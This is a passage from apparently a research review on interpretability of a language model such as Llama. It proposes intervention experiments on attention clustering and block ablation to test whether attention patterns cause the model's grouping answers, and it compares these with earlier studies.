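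To test whether attention determines the answer, the researchers could redirect one item's attention towards the other group and check whether the model moves only that item to that group. They should define the groups by the clusters in the attention matrix rather than by the true labels. The most useful items to test are those that attention puts in the wrong group. If the model makes the same mistake and corrects it after the researchers redirect the item's attention, the error in the attention probably caused the error in the answer.

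If the labels stayed the same, the model would not need the blocks to produce them. But it might still use the blocks normally and compensate through other parts when they are missing, as Xu and colleagues' model partly did without its conceptual subspace. Weakening the blocks gradually across all the layers that contain them would make such compensation easier to detect.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the other studies discussed here report an experiment of this kind, although Llama's weights are public. The experiments that moved attention off the sink used the closest method, but they strengthened links within and between groups by the same factor. Ransome removed the directions that contained the word grid, and accuracy fell. That intervention changed hidden states, however, so it did not show whether a pattern in the attention weights had any effect.
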